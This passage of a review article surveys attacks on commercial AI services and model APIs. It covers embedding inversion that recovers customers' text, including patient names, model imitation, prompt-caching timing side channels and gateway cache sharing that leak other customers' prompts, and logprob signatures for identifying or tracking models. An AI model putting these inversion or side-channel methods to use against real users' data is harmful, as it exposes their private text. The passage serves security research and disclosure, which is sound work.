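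The copying experiments are consistent with this guess. With the smaller BERT as the student, a Cohere copy trained on 100,000 examples scored 67.5 on web search, while an OpenAI copy trained on 400,000 scored 64.9. Shared ancestry would explain the difference, but so might OpenAI's longer vectors, which have three times as many entries to match.

Tamber and colleagues recommend that companies start from a less predictable model and avoid publishing details that identify it. They also point out that Cohere had released its vectors for the collection they used in training, which would save a copier the cost of the API. Another approach is watermarking, which *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) examines as a response to imitation. The company slightly alters some of its vectors so that a model trained on them inherits a detectable pattern. This doesn't prevent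 copying, but it may help the company prove where a copy came from. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) warns that under some designs, ordinary vectors can resemble marked ones by coincidence and cause false matches, because texts are not spread evenly through the embedding space.

### Recovering the customer's text

Companies that search their own documents often store the text embeddings in a vector database, which another firm may run. The text is not necessarily safe just because that firm receives only the vectors and nobody can read a document by looking at a list of 1,536 numbers.

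Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that text can often be recovered from its embedding. Earlier methods, which *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reviews, had recovered keywords or unordered sets of words. Their method, vec2text, recovered whole passages with the words in the right order.

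An embedding vector has enough capacity to store the exact wording of a short text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token passage needs at most about 480 bits, while a vector with 768 entries of 16 bits each holds 12,288. However, an embedding model may not preserve the exact wording, since it is designed to represent meaning.

Vec2text uses one model to guess a text from its embedding vector and another to revise the guess repeatedly, based on how its embedding differs from the target. Cosine similarity measures how close the two embeddings are. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In one example, the hidden text described Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had him born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its similarity was 0.85. By the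 fourth round of correction, the text was exactly right and the similarity was 1.00.

In one comparison, the method exactly recovered 52% of passages when it could embed its own guesses, but only 4% when it couldn't. An intruder with a stolen database of vectors can therefore recover far more text with access to the endpoint that produced them, and any paying customer can use a commercial model's endpoint.

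| Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens on average | 8.0% |
| GTR-base (open) | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26.0% |

Partial recovery can be just as harmful as exact recovery. The reconstructions of the clinical notes included 89% of patients' full names, although only about a quarter of the notes were recovered exactly. The names were fictitious, and researchers had inserted them into anonymized records. Longer texts are much safer from exact recovery. Morris and colleagues did not test inputs above 128 tokens, while OpenAI's embedding models accept up to 8,192.

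In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table gives the percentage of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed (Mistral) | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
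| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are lower than the 2023 figures, but that doesn't mean newer embedding models are safer, because GTR-base is the same model in both studies and its rate on Wikipedia text fell from 92% to 9%. The later study trained its inverter on different text and used a much shorter search, so the figures depend heavily on the attacker's effort. The ranking of the three models is based on one training run each and could change with another method. The high rate for health questions may also be partly due to stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model could guess with little help from the vector.

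Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN (2025), which needs only a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text (2026), which uses an existing language model and needs no training of its own. Both still require access to the embedding model.

The simplest published defence is for the customer to add random noise to the vectors before storing them. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that lowered search quality by only 2% but cut a measure of overlap between the reconstructed and original text to 13% of its previous value. They warned that an attacker who trained with noise might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) supports that warning with a method that learns to clean noisy vectors without seeing clean ones, and then inverts the result. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another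 defence, in which the user multiplies all the vectors by a secret factor. For now, the safest course is probably to protect stored vectors as carefully as the text they came from, as both Morris and colleagues and Elaasar and Lopes recommend.

All this work is about recovering the customer's text, such as a patient's name. An attacker who succeeds learns nothing about OpenAI's weights.

### Translating between embedding models

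Inversion normally requires knowing which model produced the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* whether someone could invert vectors from an unknown model by translating them into the space of a familiar one.

A small example suggests why this might work. Suppose one model represents three texts as (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), while another represents the same texts as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so both have the same cosine similarities: 0.8 between the first two texts, 0.6 between the last two and 0 between the first and third. Someone who had both sets in random order could match them by these similarities alone.

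Jha and colleagues had a harder problem because their two sets of vectors came from different texts, so there were no pairs to match. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate in both directions through a shared space. The translations have to resemble real vectors from the target model, preserve the similarities between texts, and return to roughly the original vector when translated back. The idea comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that large neural networks converge on the same representation of the world. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for text, in which the common structure is regular enough to allow translation without matched examples.

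One test covered 20 translations of vectors among five open text-embedding models. In 82% to 100% of cases, the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector was the target model's own vector for the same text.

Six of the 20 translations are weak evidence for the hypothesis because they are between models that all started from BERT, and those models' vectors could be matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 are stronger evidence, because the untranslated vectors almost never matched and vec2vec still matched 82% to 100% of them. Cosine similarity is a less useful measure here than match rate. For one pair, a simpler method reached a similarity of 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but found almost none of the right matches.

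Vec2vec was trained on Wikipedia text and search queries, and its translations were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the same 14 translations found the right match between 1% and 60% of the time. That is still far above chance, but someone with a stolen medical database might learn very little. Jha and colleagues also translated the vectors of 50 company emails and ran an inversion method on the results. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the outputs revealed some information about the original email. This is a loose standard, since one email announced that an expense report was ready for approval and its reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement".

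The training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. It needed many vectors too. In one test, 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 81% correct matches, but 10,000 gave only 1%. Later, *mini-vec2vec* (2025) used simpler, linear transformations, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) aligned different media, again without paired examples.

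The main translation experiments used only open models, so they provide no direct evidence about commercial ones. Even a perfect translator for a commercial model would only convert its outputs into another model's outputs, without revealing internals such as the original's weights, width or number of layers. The translator would also depend on what the two models have in common, whereas a company's secrets lie mostly in what makes its model different.

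The result is also hard to extend to chat models. The stronger hypothesis covers networks trained with the same objective. Embedding models learn to place related texts close together, while chat models first learn to predict the next token. Similar geometry among embedding models therefore doesn't show that a chat model's hidden states share it.

### The distance from embedding models to chat models

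OpenAI's embedding models are too old to reveal much about its current chat models. In August 2026, OpenAI's reference for the embedding endpoint listed three models, one from December 2022 and two from January 2024. OpenAI still called *text-embedding-3-large* its most capable embedding model on that model's page. Unless OpenAI has replaced these models without renaming them, they are older than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra and can't contain any of those models' weights.

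Gemini Embedding is the stronger case for a connection because it began with a chat model's weights. But Google then trained it for a different task and averaged the weights from several training runs. Published work on imitation, inversion and translation recovers none of those weights. Outsiders know about the relationship only from Google's paper, which names Gemini as the parent but doesn't give its width.

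## What shared servers and response metadata reveal

The best public evidence about the architecture of text-embedding-3-small comes from server response times. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor the returned vectors reveal it.

Providers run many customers' requests on the same machines because reserving a machine for each customer would leave most of the hardware idle. One customer's wait depends partly on other customers, because the server may be busy with their requests or may already have done some of the same work for them. Anyone can time a reply, so response time can leak information. Leaks of this kind, called side channels, have a long history in computer security. Researchers have recovered encryption keys from tiny differences in how fast a processor fetched data, and the Meltdown and Spectre attacks on processors used the same kind of signal.

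With language models, timing can expose what other customers are doing, or it can expose the model itself. Prompt caching has done both.

### Why a repeated opening is faster

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of a reply. In each layer, it computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which a step called attention uses to pass information from that token to others. For a long prompt, this processing makes up much of the time to first token, which is the wait before the reply begins.

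Many prompts begin with the same text. An application might put twenty pages of instructions before every question. Prompt caching stores the keys and values for that opening, so the server can start processing the next prompt at the point where it differs. OpenAI charges up to 95% less for the reused tokens.

This works only if the new ending would leave the stored vectors unchanged, which depends on whether tokens attend to later text. In a decoder-only model, the design behind virtually all chat models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. In an encoder such as BERT, each token attends to the whole text.

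Suppose three tokens start as the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and a layer replaces each number with an average. In a decoder-only model, the average covers the token itself and those before it, so the results are 1, 1.5 and 3. Changing the last token from 6 to 9 changes only the last result, from 3 to 4, so the server could reuse the first two. In an encoder, each average covers all three tokens, so the same change turns every result from 3 to 4 and leaves nothing to reuse.

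If a server responds faster to a text that begins like an earlier one but ends differently, the model is very probably decoder-only. A faster response to an exact repeat doesn't distinguish the two designs, because a server could store the finished answer with either one.

### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. Some sold their own models, and others ran open-weight models such as Llama. A few had announced that they cached prompts, but customers often couldn't tell who shared the cache with them.

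The team compared two sets of response times from each provider. One set came from requests that a cache would speed up, and the other from requests that it would not. Their null hypothesis was that the provider cached nothing, in which case the two sets would differ only by chance. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of each set that had arrived by the same point in time. If 70% of the first set had arrived within half a second but only 20% of the second, the gap at that point would be 0.5. They counted a result as a detection of caching only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tries.

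They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of the eight, all customers shared a cache for at least one model.

| Who shared the cache | Where the team detected it |
|---|---|
| All customers | OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure (text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models) |
| Members of one organization | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

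The second row is a check on the method, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both documented that level of sharing for those models. The audit also had at least one false negative. DeepSeek's API reported cached tokens, so its servers were caching, but its response times showed no significant difference. A negative result for any of the other eight providers is therefore weak evidence that the provider wasn't caching.

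When all customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt that begins the same way. That could matter a lot to a business whose prompts contain confidential material. Gu and colleagues tried to use these fast replies to reconstruct unknown prompts and found no practical way to do it, though they didn't claim it was impossible.

In October 2024, the researchers notified every provider whose API they had found to be caching prompts. They promised at least 60 days before publication and ended up giving more. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding endpoint before the paper came out.

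### The architecture of text-embedding-3-small

The result for text-embedding-3-small also implies that the model must be decoder-only if it is a transformer. The endpoint responded faster when two texts had the same opening and different endings. The returned vectors differed, so the server was not simply returning a stored answer. The team got the same result on Azure, which runs the same model.

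OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the inference is strong. It depends only on the model being a transformer, which hardly anyone would doubt, and on the speed-up coming from reusing keys and values, which is the standard method. The finding is also less surprising because OpenAI had described its 2022 embedding models as starting from GPT models, which are decoder-only. Gu and colleagues write that OpenAI had released no information about the architecture of its embedding models, but that is true only of the 2024 models. The timing evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the decoder-only design.

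This is still a small disclosure, since it only distinguishes between two common designs. It doesn't reveal the model's width, depth or weights, and it would only slightly help someone training an imitation, who can use the returned vectors whatever the original's design. The same test would reveal almost nothing about a chat model, since nearly everyone already assumes that chat models are decoder-only.

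The team also tested embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral and detected no caching. An encoder would give that result, as would a decoder-only model on a server without a cache, so the audit neither supports nor undermines Tamber and colleagues' suspicion that Cohere started from a variant of BERT.

When the servers returned a text's vector quickly, it differed from the usual vector for that text by about 0.0001 or less in each entry. Gu and colleagues suspect that the servers stored cached keys and values in a less precise number format than they used for fresh calculations. Some of the slower replies differed from both versions, perhaps because they came from a different type of graphics card.

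Limiting each cache to one user protects other customers' privacy but doesn't hide the architecture, because a user can compare timings within their own cache. To hide the architecture too, a company would have to turn caching off or delay the fast replies until they looked like slow ones. With the delay, caching would still save the company computing time, but customers would lose the speed.

### How a gateway undid the isolation

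By late 2025 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organization. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) asked whether caches stay separate when customers go through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The gateway studied was OpenRouter, which normally uses its own credentials with providers, so each provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as a single organization.

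Fahey tested one model at each of three providers in November and December 2025. The table shows whether one account's requests benefited from another account's cached text.

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, shared credentials | OpenRouter, customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | 100% of requests | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Yes, from timing | Not detected |
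| OpenAI | Not detected | 4.8% of requests | Not detected |

The last column shows that the shared credentials caused the sharing. It disappeared when each customer used a separate account with the provider, even though requests still passed through OpenRouter.

The Groq and Fireworks results are clear. OpenAI's 4.8% is less clear, because it is about 12 of 250 requests, far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for counting such a result as positive. It is still evidence of some sharing between accounts, since the prompts were long random sequences that were very unlikely to match by accident. The leak was much smaller than Groq's, and the paper doesn't explain why.

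The providers separated their customers correctly and OpenRouter forwarded requests in the ordinary way, but combining the two created the problem. Fahey expects that other gateways with pooled credentials could have it too. He reported the findings to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but he heard nothing after giving it access. The results are a year old and cover only three models, so they may not describe the service today.

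OpenAI states that organizations never share caches. For applications with many users, its current guide suggests that developers assign a separate cache key to each customer, partly to stop customers from checking whether someone else has sent a particular text.

Leaks through a gateway expose information about other customers. Network traffic can also expose users' information to an eavesdropper who studies the size and timing of encrypted packets, without using the API. Gu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Weiss and others that partly reconstructed chatbot replies this way, and Microsoft's Whisper Leak (2025) belongs to the same line of research. These leaks are serious problems for users, but they don't reveal how a company built its model.

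### Counts and clocks in the reply

In two of the three gateway tests, the evidence came from the count of cached tokens that Groq and OpenAI include in their usage fields, and timing alone would not have been enough. When a single account used Groq directly, replies that used the cache took longer on average than those that didn't, 0.77 seconds against 0.46.

The count reveals how the cache behaves but almost nothing about the model. OpenAI rounds it down to a multiple of 128 for GPT-5.5 and earlier, and reports it exactly for newer models. It excludes the tokens of a hidden system message that OpenAI places before every prompt. OpenAI's guide already explains most of what a customer could learn from the count, including the minimum length for caching (1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later) and how long the stored vectors last.

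Some replies also contain the server's timing. Gu and colleagues found it in more than half of the APIs they tested, often in undocumented fields of the HTTP headers, the technical information that accompanies a web response. Server timing excludes internet delays, so it should be more precise than timing measured by the customer. Using it raised the detection score for GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, but it made almost no difference for Fireworks or Lepton.

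Fireworks offered Llama models in many sizes, and cached replies were not consistently easier or harder to detect on the larger ones. The time saved by a cache therefore doesn't seem to be a useful guide to a model's size.

### How the wait grows with the prompt

The way response time grows with the length of the prompt is more informative. In a standard transformer every token attends to all the earlier ones, so a prompt of n tokens involves n(n + 1)/2 pairs. A prompt ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs. The rest of the work grows only in proportion to length. With x for the length of the prompt, the wait should therefore follow a curve of this form:

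time to first token = α + βx + γx²

The size of γ indicates how much full attention contributes. Developers can reduce this contribution in several ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. Some Chinese open models use full attention in only one layer out of four, which cuts the quadratic part to a quarter.

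In 2026 the research organization Epoch AI measured this curve for several closed models, using prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens. Length is in millions of tokens and time is in seconds. The ranges and the central estimates come from slightly different fits.

| Model | Estimate of γ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
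| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

According to the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Terra takes 0.07 seconds longer when 10,000 tokens are added to a prompt of 100,000, and 0.22 seconds longer when they are added to a prompt of a million. Claude Sonnet 5 takes 0.13 seconds longer in both cases. Prices follow a similar pattern. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same.

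Epoch AI concludes that the two companies made very different architectural choices for long prompts. The measurements support this well for Sonnet but not for Opus, whose range includes Terra's value of 8.0. A model with as much curvature as Terra's could have produced the same noisy data. Epoch AI describes the Opus result as consistent with linear growth in the main text but as inconclusive in the appendix, which seems the better description.

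A clean straight line suggests that full attention accounts for little of Sonnet's wait, but it doesn't show which alternative Anthropic uses. The serving system could also produce a straight line, for example by giving longer prompts more hardware. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Sol's γ is 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's, which suggests that something changed, but either a new architecture or new serving software could explain the drop.

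*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a more ambitious method, NightVision, which estimates width, depth and parameter count, partly from response times. The evaluation covers 32 open models, both dense and mixture-of-experts. However, the researchers ran the timing tests on their own servers, where no other customers competed for the hardware. They also had to assume some proportions of the architecture, and used values typical of Llama 3 8B where a model's real ones were unavailable. A commercial service would add noise from queues and routing, and a closed model may not have Llama's proportions.

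### Model size from speed and price

Most public guesses about the size of closed models rest on two numbers that companies disclose or users can measure, price and output speed. Speed is related to size because the hardware has to read all the active parameters from memory to produce each token. If a machine reads 4 trillion bytes per second and the model has 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, a reply can be generated at 40 tokens per second at most. A model with half as many active parameters could reach 80.

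The original model could do the same if the company split it across two machines or stored each parameter in half a byte. Extra machines cost money, so price could help distinguish these cases, but outsiders don't know the company's profit margin or how many customers' replies a server handles together. Handling more replies together makes each token cheaper, because the server can advance them all with one reading of the weights.

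Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, made the best-known estimates of this kind while at Epoch AI.

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | none given |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | 400 billion |

Erdil calculated the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. A version about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. He assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI's technical report doesn't give, so GPT-4o would have about 225 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

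His broader claim, that the leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4, is better supported than either number. GPT-4o was several times cheaper and faster than its predecessors, and contemporary open models with 70 to 123 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index of benchmarks. The totals are less certain because speed depends mostly on active parameters. If GPT-4o used a much smaller share of its parameters for each token than the scaled-down GPT-4 in the calculation, it could have far more than 200 billion parameters and still run at the observed speed.

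*Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, 2026) is a newer attempt that uses price alone. It fitted a curve to the input prices of models with known parameter counts, then applied that curve to closed models. Price and size were moderately correlated, and the correlation rose from 0.38 for models released in 2024 to 0.80 for those released in 2026.

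The resulting estimates are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at 46 trillion parameters, with a range from 14 to 150 trillion, and GPT-5.2 Pro at 144,560 trillion. Premoli and colleagues say that the GPT-5.2 Pro figure is probably wrong and include it to show where the method fails. But the problem extends to less extreme prices. In the 2026 fit, doubling the price quadruples the estimated size. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and is estimated at 11.5 trillion parameters, so if OpenAI had charged $5 for the same model, the estimate would have been 46 trillion. GPT-5.2 is cheaper than GPT-5.4 but is estimated at 74 trillion, because the curve for 2025 is even steeper.

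Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose sizes are public, and the prices they charge are only a loose guide to size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) compared these prices and found that neither total nor active parameter counts fully determined them. Models with similar active parameter counts had different prices, and providers often set prices close to the original developer's, which suggests that they were following a reference price as well as covering their costs.

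Outsiders have had very little to check these estimates against. For a 2026 study of computing demand, Epoch AI used the open model Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for a typical frontier model. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Those models came out long ago, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the forecast was right.

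The methods can instead be compared with one another, but the results aren't encouraging. Li puts the uncertainty of speed-and-price estimates at a factor of two or more, and that of his own test of obscure facts at about three. But his factor of three comes from tests on open models of known size, while Erdil's factor of two was his own judgement of a rough method. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version of Li's analysis and found that undocumented scoring choices and ambiguous questions had inflated the results. Correcting these problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They take the change as a sign of how fragile the method was and don't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed some of the questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, Benjamin and Lawrence's corrected figure is about 1.1 trillion, while the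 price method gives 46 trillion.

xAI has provided the closest thing to an official check on Li's test. Elon Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The first version of Li's test estimated that Grok 4.20, a related model, had 110 billion parameters when it answered directly and 540 billion when it reasoned first. Musk's remark doesn't establish that Grok 4.20 is the same size as Grok 4, but if it is, even the higher estimate was too low by a factor of more than five.

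## Telling which model is being served and when it changes

Customers have reason to care whether an endpoint serves the model they are paying for and whether that model has changed since they tested it. These questions usually matter more to them than how many parameters the model has. Identification means finding out which model an endpoint serves, and change detection means finding out whether that model has changed. Both differ from disclosure, which means learning about a model's internals, such as its width or weights.

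A customer can detect a change in an endpoint without learning anything about the model's layers. If the customer sends the same question every hour and the probability of the answer "yes" stays near 62% for weeks, then settles at 55%, something has changed. Knowing an internal fact, such as the model's width, isn't enough to identify the model, since different models can have the same width, as the two gpt-oss models do.

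### A signature in the scores

Because of the softmax bottleneck, every ordinary language model's outputs have a measurable signature that distinguishes it from other models. All of a model's scores lie in one subspace, which is determined by its output matrix. Two models trained separately have different output matrices, so their scores lie in different subspaces even if the models have the same width.

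In the four-token model that illustrated the bottleneck, the logprobs of tokens 2 and 4 always add up to twice the logprob of token 1. In its first output, they were −1.44 and −3.44, which add up to −4.88, twice token 1's −2.44. If fine-tuning changes the last row of the output matrix from (2, −1) to (2, −1.1), the sum for the same hidden state comes out 0.2 too low, and anyone who knows the rule can tell that the output matrix is different. A new hidden prompt would change the hidden state, and with it all the logprobs, but the rule would still hold. Real models have many more such rules. LLaMA 7B, with 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, has nearly 28,000.

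Finlayson and colleagues used this difference to interpret changes in a closed model. Their table includes LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions.

| Scores | Subspace | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | LoRA update |
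| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tune |

The rows follow from the algebra, but each allows other explanations. A different model would also change both the scores and the subspace, and new hardware could shift the scores slightly with no change to the model. The paper leaves a working test for LoRA updates to future work.

Their evidence comes from the open Pythia models, whose developers published many checkpoints (copies saved during training). They took an output from the smallest model, Pythia-70M, at training step 120,000 and measured how closely the subspaces of various checkpoints could reproduce it. Only the checkpoint that had produced the output fit, and even those saved just before and after it did not. The result is clean, but the model is far smaller than any commercial one and the researchers had its complete scores.

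Identifying a model by its linear signature also reveals its hidden size, because anyone who has measured the subspace can count its dimensions.

### Recognizing a fine-tuned copy

Finlayson and colleagues suggested using the signature to catch companies that sell an open model under another name in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence, but a company could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly. The signature is useful for detecting updates because small changes to the model alter it, but this also makes it bad at showing which model another was derived from.

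*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a trace of a model's origin that usually survives fine-tuning. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled its training texts, a model derived from the developer's own will also predict the later ones better, while an unrelated model would do so only by chance. Because the order was random, the developer can calculate exactly how often an unrelated model would show as strong a correlation between a text's position in training and how well the model predicts it.

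The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one observed would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. A model trained separately on much the same text showed almost no correlation.

They also tested whether text alone was enough, since that is all a developer would have if it suspected that a social media account was using its model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect's text. Another needed only a few hundred, but the developer had to retrain the last part of its own model several times on reshuffled data.

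Only someone who knows the training order can run these tests, so they are more useful to a developer tracing its own model than to a customer trying to identify GPT-5. A positive result would also indirectly disclose the model's likely architecture if the parent is open, because a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's architecture, which anyone could look up.

### A signature that is harder to forge

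A signature is less useful as proof if others can fake it. The linear signature is easy to fake because any weighted sum of a model's outputs lies in the same subspace. A forger could collect enough outputs to span the subspace, then combine them into new ones that pass the test.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, studied a second constraint, which comes from normalization. This step rescales the model's internal vector just before the output matrix. In nearly all current models, it gives the vector a fixed length, so the vector lies on a sphere. The output matrix then stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, and all the model's scores lie on that surface.

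Adding two points on a curved surface doesn't generally give another point on that surface. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1, but their sum, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre. As far as the researchers know, a forger would first have to work out the shape of the whole ellipse. For a model with hidden size d, that takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, compared with only d for the subspace. At a hidden size of 4,096, working out the ellipse takes about 8.4 million outputs.

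| Model | Hidden size | Cost of the outputs | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $1,056 | 4 years |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | $150,699 | not given |
| A model like Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | $16.5 million | 16,167 years |

The costs use OpenAI's prices from September 2025. The times are much less certain because the researchers extrapolated them from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions, and they advise treating them with caution. They also can't rule out a faster method. With known methods, the computation grows steeply, as roughly the sixth power of the hidden size, but this is much weaker than the guarantees cryptographers expect.

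Checking an output against a known ellipse takes little computation. The researchers generated outputs from four open models and an earlier checkpoint of one of them. They then altered each output to fit the other models' subspaces, in effect forging those models' linear signatures. The ellipse still identified the true source every time, by a margin of several orders of magnitude.

They propose that companies give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the company denied producing it, the third party could check the scores. The company would disclose part of the model's last layer, but only to that third party.

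The scheme needs an API that returns logprobs. Someone could also splice saved genuine outputs into a reply the model never wrote, although the researchers think checking whether the parts are consistent would often expose this. The ellipse is hard to forge, but a company that wanted to disown its outputs could easily remove it by altering the scores or the weights. The scheme therefore works best for a company that wants to prove an output is its own.

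### Watching a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a customer can detect changes to a model from the logprobs for one token of output, without measuring a subspace. The test repeatedly sends the same one-letter prompt and compares the logprobs of the most likely first tokens between two periods.

Logprobs vary even when nobody has changed anything. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group affects how the calculations are rounded. Successive requests may also go to different graphics cards. Over two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs that GPT-4.1 gave for a single letter fluctuated around steady averages. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare average logprobs and calculate how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

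Suppose five readings of one logprob from last week are all near −0.50 and five from this week are all near −0.60. There are 252 ways to divide ten readings into two groups of five, and only two give a gap this large: the real division and the same division with the weeks swapped. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a result would be less than 1%.

The team measured the test's sensitivity on 290 altered versions of five open models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared their test with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with the text comparison from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024).

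| Test | AUC over all changes (guessing scores 0.5) | Smallest share of deleted weights it detected reliably | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token logprobs | 0.92 | 1/1,024 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Text comparison | 0.67 | 1/2 | $146 |

The logprob test detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. But all three tests struggled to detect LoRA updates, probably because these change the weights so little. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step. The logprob test's overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its advantages are its lower cost and its sensitivity to small changes.

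The test works only where an API returns logprobs. In 2025 the team sent a request to every endpoint listed on the gateway OpenRouter. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned logprobs when asked. These endpoints served all of xAI's models, several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They counted 37 suspected changes, using a deliberately high threshold that would miss many small ones. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, more than their share of the monitoring explains, so public weights evidently don't guarantee a stable service. The endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation, about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other companies' endpoints had 34 in 31.5 years, about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

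### What a detected change can mean

None of the 37 changes has a confirmed cause. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At one endpoint the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, so the provider probably changed only the tokenizer.

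The test can't distinguish a new graphics card from a new model or show whether behaviour has become less safe, so a harmless software upgrade could set off the same alarm as the removal of a safety measure. A large shift in the logprobs for the letter "x" doesn't necessarily mean a large shift in how the model answers a dangerous request. Chauvin and colleagues see the test as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller investigation, which seems right.

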